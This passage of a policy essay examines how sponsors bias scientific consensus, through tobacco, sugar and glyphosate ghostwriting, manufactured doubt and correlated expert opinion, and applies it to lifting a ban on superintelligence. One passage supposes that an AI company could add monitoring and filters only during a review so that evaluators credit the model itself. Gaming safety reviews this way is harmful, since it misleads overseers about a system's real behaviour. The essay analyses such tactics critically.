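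The propagandist fails when the studies are large, when the difference between the treatments is large, or when policy makers listen to enough scientists. If each study has 100 patients, the misleading share falls from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 patients it nearly disappears. Adding more scientists does not reliably help, because a policy maker who has time to listen to only ten learns nothing from the rest, while the propagandist gets more stray results to forward. Weatherall and colleagues count a misleading study twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern stayed much the same.

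In these simulations, the policy makers end up wrong even though the scientists, who see the evidence unfiltered, are more than 99% confident of the truth. A consensus condition that polled only those scientists would therefore give the right answer. But if "scientists" includes thousands of people in neighbouring fields who follow the subject through summaries, most voters are in the policy makers' position.

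### Ghostwriting reviews

Most experts who have an opinion on a product have read a review of the studies, not the studies themselves, so a sponsor that controls the review can influence far more people than one that controls a study.

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined 106 reviews and checked each author's ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and a tie to the industry was the only factor that predicted its conclusion.

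Sponsors sometimes commission a review from outside experts instead of writing it themselves. In the 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation paid Harvard nutritionists for a review that played down the evidence linking sugar to heart disease. They published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without disclosing who had paid. Cristin Kearns and her colleagues uncovered the arrangement and published the documents in 2016. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the trade group initiated the work, examined drafts and made clear that it wanted to protect sugar's reputation. Kearns and her colleagues argue that the nutritionists held the evidence against sugar to a harsher standard than the evidence against fat.

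In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Another employee had hoped the review would become "the" reference on the subject, as Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study the history of science, recount in Undark (2025).

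Other researchers cited Monsanto's ghostwritten paper 614 times, which puts it in the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate, and they kept citing it without criticism after emails released in court revealed the ghostwriting. The journal retracted it only in late 2025, after Kaurov and Oreskes made a formal request (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). The editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had brought the matter to him before. In his retraction notice, he objected to the hidden co-writers and to the authors' reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. He added that the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto (quoted in Nestle, 2026).

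Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replies that the review openly thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. It did, but a reader who sees a company thanked for "scientific support" will not guess that its staff wrote the text. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

The dispute has since spread. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) covers an inquiry into a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Kirkland denies that the 2013 paper was ghostwritten, and a co-author of the 2015 paper stands by its integrity. But according to an agency memo that Mother Jones obtained, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential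 2013 paper and kept relying on it. The Society of Environmental Journalists summarized the memo in *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026).

### Placing allies on panels

A sponsor with a few committed allies on a panel has to persuade a smaller share of the other members. The allies can also help draft the summary and decide which studies to discuss, and an ally who is a respected scientist may sway colleagues.

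A company can also set up its own panel. In the 1970s Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, recruited a Food and Nutrition Advisory Council to help it answer attacks on sugar. One key member was Fredrick Stare, the chairman of Harvard's nutrition department, who had been advising the Sugar Research Foundation since 1965. *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's public relations, points out that he was also the senior author of the 1967 review. An outsider might have counted the review and the council as two independent endorsements.

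The evidence on government bodies is more about research agendas than safety votes. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses internal documents to trace the industry's influence on the research priorities of the National Caries Program, a US government programme against tooth decay begun in 1971. A sponsor's ally who helps set research priorities may never have to vote on safety, because later panels can't consider studies that were never commissioned.

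### Better studies and better products

The funding effect could arise without any manipulation. Companies can afford large, well-run trials, and they invest in products that they already have reason to think will work. Both would produce more favourable results.

The Cochrane review tests the first half of this reply. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for methodological bias cannot explain the gap between company studies and others. This rules out crude sloppiness by the companies, and it makes better technique, as those checks measure it, an unlikely explanation too. But a trial can pass every check and still favour the sponsor through its choice of question or comparison, which the checks can miss.

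On safety, the argument that sponsors run better studies works against the companies. A large, careful trial is more likely to detect both a drug's benefits and its harms. If sponsors really ran better studies, they should report more harm for an equally risky product.

A company that drops its weak candidates early will have a better record than a university that tests whatever looks interesting, and a pooled comparison across many products can't fully separate this advantage from bias. One Cochrane result avoids this problem because it compares each study's conclusions with that study's own results. In the six papers that looked at this, the two were 17% less likely to agree when industry had sponsored the study (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%). A better product would improve the results, but it would give the authors no reason to draw conclusions that go beyond them.

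The 106 reviews of passive smoking all assessed the same hazard, so differences between products can't explain their different conclusions. The reviews don't show that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. This uncertainty matters less than it seems for a consensus condition, because companies can influence a consensus through industrial selection, which works entirely by funding people who already agree with the sponsor.

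### From findings to consensus

All of this is good evidence that sponsors can shift findings and reviews, but there is much less evidence that a sponsor has shifted a whole field's opinion.

The industry's own authors were nearly unanimous in clearing passive smoking of harm, but the rest of the field barely changed its view. Among reviews by authors without industry ties, 87% did not clear passive smoking. Adding the industry's reviews lowers that figure to 63%, a large change for anyone who decides by counting papers. This made a fairly clear verdict of harm look contested, but it came nowhere near producing agreement on safety.

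The sugar case is weaker than its reputation suggests. In press interviews, members of the team that found the documents said the Harvard review had delayed a consensus on sugar and heart disease for decades. When challenged, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and colleagues (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that their papers had claimed only that the industry may have a long history of influence. Columbia University's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat* summarizes David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer's case against a "sugar conspiracy". They point out that the Harvard group already blamed saturated fat before the sugar money arrived. The group had just confirmed that long-held view in a study partly funded by the dairy industry, even though the finding went against that industry's interests. The American Heart Association had also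 already told Americans to eat less saturated fat.

Johns and Oppenheimer have the stronger argument about this review, since nobody has shown that it would have read differently without the money. Their defence does not clear the industry of industrial selection as Holman and Bruner describe it, because a sponsor can practise that by finding a sincere scientist with convenient views and paying for a prominent article. To show that the review changed nutritionists' views, a historian would have to compare those views before and after it was published, ideally both in places where it was widely read and in places where it wasn't.

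Glyphosate comes closer to a real consensus, at least among regulators, most of whom consider it unlikely to cause cancer. The main dissenter is the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Monsanto's ghostwriting did not produce the majority view and that the journal should reinstate the review. It argues that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that later panels saw all the data and reached similar conclusions, and that the European Food Safety Authority decided in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment.

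Their strongest point is that a ghostwritten review can still be correct, and the retraction notice took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, the science writer Health Nerd (2026) reviewed three documents that a US government institute published in November and found no new data and little support for a link to cancer.

But some of the later confirmations aren't independent of Monsanto. Borgert and colleagues rely on the 2015 Greim review, which had a Monsanto employee among its named authors and is now under investigation. Greim also signed their editorial, as did the editor-in-chief of the journal that published his review. Of the 66 signatories, five list the consulting firm Exponent and two list the Dow Chemical Company as a present or former employer, although many others are university professors. The critics have ties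 too. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for further retractions, has testified as an expert for people suing over Roundup.

A direct test would be to repeat the assessment without the suspect papers. The EPA told The New Lede that its updated assessment would not rely on the retracted review (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The agency expected to release a draft in 2026, but in September it announced a wider review with the health department (Gillam, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, 2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued for a decade that glyphosate is dangerous, so the agencies will have to show that the new review is independent of him as well as of Bayer.

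## AI companies as employers, funders and lobbyists of AI experts

A frontier AI company already employs many of the people whose opinion could decide whether a ban on superintelligence ends, and it owns the systems they would need to study. Sugar and tobacco companies had to seek out scientists to pay, but an AI company can shift expert opinion through ordinary hiring, even if nobody there intends to.

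### Where the experts work

Companies have come to dominate AI research. They built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then their image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. The gap in spending probably explains most of this. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

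Companies still build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, and universities built only one without an industry partner. OpenAI alone released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for their performance, historical significance or citations, so the count leaves some models out. It also doesn't measure where experts work, but a researcher who has never worked at one of these companies has probably never trained a frontier model.

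In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Among those who took jobs in industry, universities or government, industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. Stanford HAI argues that this fall challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities, but companies hired about as many of these graduates in 2024 (288) as in 2022 (280). Their share fell because university hires rose from 79 to 145. A poll of academics could therefore include more young AI researchers than before.

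A university that rehires a researcher from an AI company usually can't give her the computing power she had there. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI attributes the growth to the largest cloud companies' data centres and to demand for frontier models. In Canada, academic demand for the chips used in AI grew 25-fold in about a decade, and by the early 2020s the national research platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

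### Why outsiders cannot check claims about unreleased models

Outside researchers can test a released model by sending it questions, usually through an interface that the company controls. They can't query a model the company keeps to itself, so to test it they would need a copy, or the code, data and computing power to build one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a summary by Fudan University. Testing an older, released model is a poor substitute, because the unreleased model's new abilities are the ones most likely to be dangerous.

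Governments can sometimes get access that academics can't. But Yew and Judge point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its evaluation results or reveal whether the company that made the model acted on them. The institute cites security and intellectual property, which are both reasonable concerns. As a result, though, a few officials may know how a model behaved while the rest of the field has to take the company's word for it.

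Access on a company's terms has misled researchers before. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) draws on documented cases, mostly at social media companies. It includes no experiment or systematic sample, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In one case, researchers who joined a Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Nothing suggests that Meta did this deliberately, but the researchers had no second source to compare the data with.

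While Meta and a group of academics were studying how its platforms affected the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which were not disclosed in the published work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. An AI company could likewise add monitoring and filters to a model only during a review, and experts who saw only the test results would credit the model itself with the good behaviour.

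### Pay, secrecy and grants

Industry experts have a financial stake in the verdict through their salaries and, often, their shares. If a researcher holds $3 million of stock in a company that would lose a third of its value if a ban stayed in place, ending the ban is worth $1 million to her. But if thousands of experts vote, her vote will almost never decide the outcome, so the money gives her little reason to lie. It probably matters more that she chose the job, that her friends work there too, and that a verdict of "unsafe" would mean her own work is dangerous. She can be sincere and still be slower than an outsider to reach that verdict.

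Confidentiality terms affect what people outside the company can read. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies generally bind their scientists to secrecy and require them to get approval before publishing. If a company approves reassuring papers more readily than worrying ones, the public record will be skewed toward reassurance, as in the earlier example, where the sponsor published four studies and withheld the other 16. The best-known dispute of this kind involved Timnit Gebru. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, while Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation.

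A company can also avoid collecting evidence of harm. A court can order it to hand over a buried study, as the Monsanto emails show, but can't recover data that nobody collected. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. They said that Meta deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

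AI companies also reach into universities through grants and computing credits. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has paid university staff to develop tests for language models. Like sponsors in other industries, these companies can choose which research questions to fund. A laboratory that depends on donated computing time also has a reason to avoid displeasing the donor, because it may need to ask for more.

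It is hard to tell how far companies' ties to AI experts shape the field's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched company documents from 2022 to 2025 and the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for words linked to different harms. Companies and academics both concentrated on false information and discrimination. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health, which the companies also neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics are following industry's lead, but they present this as their own perception. Academics and companies may instead both prefer problems that are easy to measure. A keyword search will also miss papers that use different words.

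Readers also can't easily tell which academics have taken company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's research blog who had received grants or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, because it is between people and papers, and some recipients may have published nothing from the grant. More worryingly, they found papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests. These researchers probably didn't think the money mattered, but they would also think that if it had influenced them without their noticing.

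### Lobbying and the fight over who counts as an expert

The fullest evidence on how AI companies try to influence American policy comes from 17 anonymous interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

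| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information reaches officials | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

These figures count opinions, not acts of influence, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. Flooding scored low even though it is a central danger in Wagner's theory. However, in early 2024 the United States had no general-purpose AI regulations in force and few formal procedures to flood. A consensus condition with a standing review panel would create such a procedure.

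Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and most worried about rules that were too weak, not rules designed to shut out competitors. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the interviewees agreed on little else. This disagreement makes the first step of the Carpenter–Moss test, stating what the public interest required, very difficult for AI policy in general.

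Industry does most of the lobbying on AI. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels that year, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI. Election spending influences officials more as a threat. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped industry interference more widely. It found many large donations to political parties, as well as public officials who own shares in companies under regulation, according to the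 University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

For a consensus condition, AI executives' reported efforts to change who counts as an expert matter more than the companies' lobbying. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and out of date, and promote "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. If lawmakers accepted that view, they would limit the list of experts to the companies' employees. They may be tempted to accept it, because lawmakers who know that they lack expertise turn to those who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise have their own interests in the outcome.

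Yew and Judge describe a subtler way to influence a verdict. They analysed corporate documents and policy submissions using a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 for technologies that help companies avoid or change the law. They found that companies' voluntary safety policies present AI safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, but that when legislators propose binding rules, companies call the same science "nascent", or too young to support them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to regulate the subject of a Californian bill "too prescriptively, too early".

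Yew and Judge do not show that any of this changed a law, and they do not claim that the tests are useless. A company can consistently hold both positions, because a test may be good enough to guide its own decisions but too crude to write into a statute. But a consensus condition would reverse the incentive. Immature science would keep the ban in place, so a company that wants to build would have to argue that the tests are reliable. If a company changed its view of the tests soon after such a law passed, and the tests had not improved, that would be good evidence that its interests had shaped its view.

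### Why 100 colleagues can count as five experts

If 90 of 100 experts at the same company call a system safe, their agreement would be strong evidence only if their errors were independent. Colleagues see the same internal test results and hear the same arguments, and the same managers hired them. When one of them is wrong, others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Let each expert's estimate of a system's safety equal the truth plus an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *n* estimates then has a variance of

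σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

For *m* independent experts, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Experts asked | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
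| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Asking more colleagues soon helps very little, because the group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between its members. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a fifth of one independent expert.

Asking people at different companies helps much more. If the 100 experts came equally from five companies, with a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues and zero between experts at different companies, they would be equivalent to about 21 independent experts. If the correlation between experts at different companies were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about eight. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because frontier researchers move between companies and read the same papers.

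The 0.2 is illustrative, and the real value would be hard to measure because the formula concerns shared errors rather than agreement. A hundred experts might all call a bridge safe because each has checked the calculations, in which case they may be reliable, or because they all trusted the same faulty calculation. A survey of their opinions would give the same result in both cases. The formula also doesn't cover a bias common to the whole industry. If everyone with shares in AI companies leans towards "safe" by the same amount, averaging over more companies doesn't reduce the bias.

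Insiders know more than outsiders, which a head count ignores. If access to internal tests cut the error variance of each insider's estimate to a quarter of an outsider's, 100 insiders with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 19 independent outsiders instead of five. Leaving insiders out would therefore be a mistake, but the formula is a reason not to treat a large number of them as a large amount of evidence.

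### What insiders said in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, a number of AI company insiders publicly said the technology was unsafe, which suggests that jobs and shares do not by themselves decide what insiders believe.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade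 above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The broadest account came from the news site Axios on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new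 safety requirements could slow its releases.

These statements deserve more weight than reassurance from the same people would, because most of the speakers have a financial interest in offering reassurance. The advertising value of calling a product "too powerful to release" could explain a press release, but it doesn't explain why someone would resign and call his employer irresponsible.

It is much less certain how many employees are worried. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and people who are worried have more reason to call a reporter than people who aren't. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the worried staff make up 10% or 70%. Outsiders also can't test the models in question, so they can't confirm the employees' warnings, just as they couldn't confirm a promise of safety. Many of the employees' doubts concern particular models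 and the controls available today, so some employees may not be committed opponents and might vote to lift a ban once those controls improved.

Hubinger's estimate suggests how far one well-placed insider is from judging AI safe. It covers AI in general over ten years, not a particular system that has passed a review. But suppose an expert gave a proposed superintelligence a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of meeting the standard. By the threshold *p* > *L*/(*L* + *R*), she should support lifting the ban only if she thinks wrongly lifting it would be less than nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it until the next review, which very few people would believe about extinction.

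Not all AI company employees call their employers' technology safe. Employment may still make them somewhat less worried than they would otherwise be, but researchers can't test this by comparing them with similar outsiders, because the outsiders haven't seen the same evidence.

How a law collects insiders' opinions would also matter. A company's official submission would give its management's view. Mills's sources spoke to a reporter and Coxon spoke as he left, so a secret ballot of employees might produce a very different result from corporate statements.

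### If the worried staff leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took his advice, the balance of opinion among the remaining staff would shift without anyone changing their mind.

If a company employs 1,000 experts, of whom 600 think its technology is safe and 400 do not, a poll of them finds 60% support for lifting a ban. If 200 of the worried experts resign, the same 600 supporters make up 75% of those who remain. If the company then hires 200 replacements, 90% of whom think the technology is safe, support rises to 78%, even though the company has not dismissed or persuaded anyone. The 90% figure is plausible because people who expect a company to cause a catastrophe rarely apply to work there. This is industrial selection again,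 except that the critics remove themselves.

The effect on a consensus condition depends on whether former employees still count. If the list of experts includes them, the 200 who left keep their votes and the original 1,000 remain split 60 to 40. But their knowledge will soon be out of date. Someone who left in October 2026 will not have seen the models her old company trains in 2027, and the company can truthfully point this out. Confidentiality terms may also stop her from describing what she did see.

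Experts still have good reason to leave AI companies. Someone who joins a university or a government institute no longer depends on the company for her salary, although she may still hold its shares. Over time, her errors should correlate less with those of her former colleagues. Outside institutions badly need people who have trained frontier models, and 20 such people spread across several institutions could add more independent judgement than another few hundred inside one company.

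A company with no worried staff has fewer people who might object to a bad test or tell outsiders about it. Mills's report relied on people who knew about the companies' internal debates, and there may be less to report if one side has left. Later reviewers would probably learn most if some of the worried staff left and others stayed. But nobody coordinates these decisions, and the most worried employees have the strongest reason to leave first.

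## How opponents can keep agreement from ever being reached

A company that wants a ban lifted has to get experts to agree, but an opponent can keep the ban in place just by preventing agreement. Preventing expert agreement is a tactic the tobacco industry used for decades.

The heads of almost every major American cigarette company met in New York in December 1953 and decided to fight the evidence against smoking through public relations, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*. In 1969, marketing staff at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the method in a proposal for advertisements. "Doubt is our product," they wrote, calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

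Manufactured doubt is apparent scientific uncertainty that someone keeps alive to delay a decision. It takes much less work to produce than a rival theory. To argue that something else caused smokers' lung cancer, tobacco companies would have had to name the cause, show that smokers were exposed to it more often than other people, and defend the claim against new data. To create doubt, they only had to find a weakness in each study, and every study has one. Their objections didn't have to be consistent with each other, and they made no claim of their own that others could refute. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute* quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the approach as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

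Delay helped tobacco companies because cigarettes stayed on sale while the argument went on. Project Syndicate describes how other industries have learned that they can postpone the cost of protecting people for years by calling for more research. Under a consensus condition, delay instead helps those who want the product kept off the market, such as moral opponents or a rival industry it threatens.

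### Three ways to keep an argument going

One way is to demand proof that a technology cannot cause harm, which no developer can supply. As with the liver drug described earlier, a trial of 3,000 people will usually catch a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million people, and no trial can show that the rate is zero.

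Opponents can also raise a new hazard whenever researchers answer the last one. Suppose a product is completely safe, opponents name 20 possible hazards in turn, and the study of each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and each one can justify another round of studies. Raising new hazards is often right, though. A drug that spares the limbs of unborn children might still damage their kidneys, and a regulator who checked only for harms seen before would miss it. It looks more like obstruction when opponents knew about a hazard for years and held it back until their other objections had failed.

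Opponents can also collect signatures. In 1998 the biochemist and conservative activist Arthur Robinson began a petition against the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases. It claimed that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases will cause catastrophic heating, and 31,487 people signed it, according to PolitiFact. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* describes the sparsely attended press briefing where Robinson announced that he had passed 30,000 names. Signing required only a bachelor's degree in a science or a related field, as Snopes points out, so most signatories didn't need to know anything about the climate. The journal PNAS disavowed any link to a manuscript associated with the petition, and a 2021 review of 88,125 climate papers put the consensus above 99%, according to Gigafact (2025).

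A petition records how many people signed, but not how many could have. If a field has 10,000 specialists who all agree, a petition signed by 31,487 outsiders can look like an overwhelming majority against them. Any rule that let those outsiders vote would also have to admit every other science graduate in the country, which would make the signatories a small minority. Petitions are therefore much more effective against a law that just says "scientists" than against one that specifies a fixed list of experts.

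### When doubt is worth paying for

Bramoullé and Orset (2018), in *Manufacturing doubt*, modelled an industry that wants to avoid regulation. Scientists put the probability that its activity is harmful at *p*. The industry can buy reports that say it is harmless. Citizens mistake these for independent studies, and the government regulates according to what citizens believe. After *m* reports, their belief in harm is

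*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)λᵐ),

where λ is how many times likelier an honest experiment is to be right than wrong. In an example from the 2015 working paper, Bramoullé and Orset make each experiment right 64.7% of the time, so λ is about 1.83. For their chosen costs and benefits, the industry does best by holding the public's belief at 30%. The formula then gives the number of reports it buys.

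| Scientists' belief in harm | Reports bought | Public's belief in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 95% | 6.3 | 30% |
| 98% | 0 | 98% |

In Bramoullé and Orset's model, an industry spends more on misleading the public as scientists become surer that its activities are harmful. The spending stops abruptly once scientists are more than 97% sure, because misleading the public then costs the industry more than lax regulation is worth. The industry's efforts to cast doubt may therefore peak just before a dispute ends. Bramoullé and Orset think this result fits industry's sudden reversals on tobacco and climate change.

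The same formula applies to opponents of a banned technology, who need fewer misleading reports to keep the ban in place when the standard for lifting it is stricter. Suppose scientists are 99% sure the technology is safe, and the ban ends only when the public is at least 90% sure. Four misleading reports are enough to hold the public just below that level. If the public had to be only 50% sure, it would take about eight.

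The model also suggests that a rival industry would eventually give up, since the delay it pays for is worth only so much to it. A person who thinks the technology is evil may never stop. In another model, by Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, doubt becomes useful when acting has a fixed cost for the policymaker. Ending a ban meets that condition, because it takes up a legislature's time and exposes whoever votes for it to blame.

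In Bramoullé and Orset's model, citizens can be fooled but scientists never are. That makes the Statement on Superintelligence's requirement of "strong public buy-in" look more vulnerable than its scientific requirement. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford found that even brief exposure to misinformation about climate change made people think scientists agreed less, which tended to reduce support for action (Dolan 2025). But scientists may be susceptible too. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Seepage* that, for psychological reasons, contrarian talk about uncertainty can affect the climate researchers it is aimed at.

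In the model, an independent funding agency can sometimes defeat the industry by paying for so many experiments that scientists become nearly certain, but a ban may make those experiments illegal.

### Does a conditional ban become permanent?

Critics of consensus conditions can combine these points into an argument that such a ban will never end:

1. Experts must agree almost unanimously.
2. Some experts will oppose ending the ban whatever the evidence.
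3. The ban prevents the research that would persuade the others.
4. Nobody has to review the ban.

The statement asks only for "broad" consensus, not near unanimity. The philosopher of science Boaz Miller notes in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) that consensus doesn't mean unanimity, and cites an argument that total agreement is suspicious because coercion or groupthink would explain it best. But if the law sets no numerical threshold, opponents can point to any dissent and say the condition hasn't been met. Climate sceptics still do this with 99% agreement. A legislature could remove this argument by setting a threshold, but that would make agreement easier to manufacture.

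Some opposition to superintelligence doesn't depend on safety evidence. Max Tegmark, whose institute organized the statement, has said that faith leaders signed it out of concern for human dignity, and that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared workers would come to depend on handouts. But most of these opponents aren't scientists, so they have no vote on the scientific condition. With a 90% threshold, opponents could block agreement permanently only if more than a tenth of the experts on the list would never change their minds. Nobody has shown that such a group exists in AI. The field's best-known pessimists give technical reasons that new results could in principle overturn.

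The statement doesn't require a review. That gap is the easiest to close, since a law can set a date for one. But a review only makes someone reconsider the question, and they will probably reach the same answer if the evidence hasn't changed.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the condition never ends the ban, which a legislature could still repeal. And a permanent ban is a mistake only if the technology meets the safety standard, so if superintelligence can't be made safe, experts are right never to agree that it is.

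That leaves the claim that the ban blocks the decisive research, on which the argument mostly depends.

### Ball and Tegmark on testing before building

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the statement with Tegmark in 2025 on Liron Shapira's podcast (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball argued that researchers would have to build "at least big parts of" superintelligence and study them in a constrained setting to establish whether it is safe, because speculation can't settle the question. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do this research, and that group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which he thought could also be dangerous.

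Tegmark replied that other industries already face such a test. Companies that want to sell medicines or aircraft must satisfy independent experts with no money at stake. The developer of a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. He said a law for AI wouldn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and leave companies to show that their systems won't cause them.

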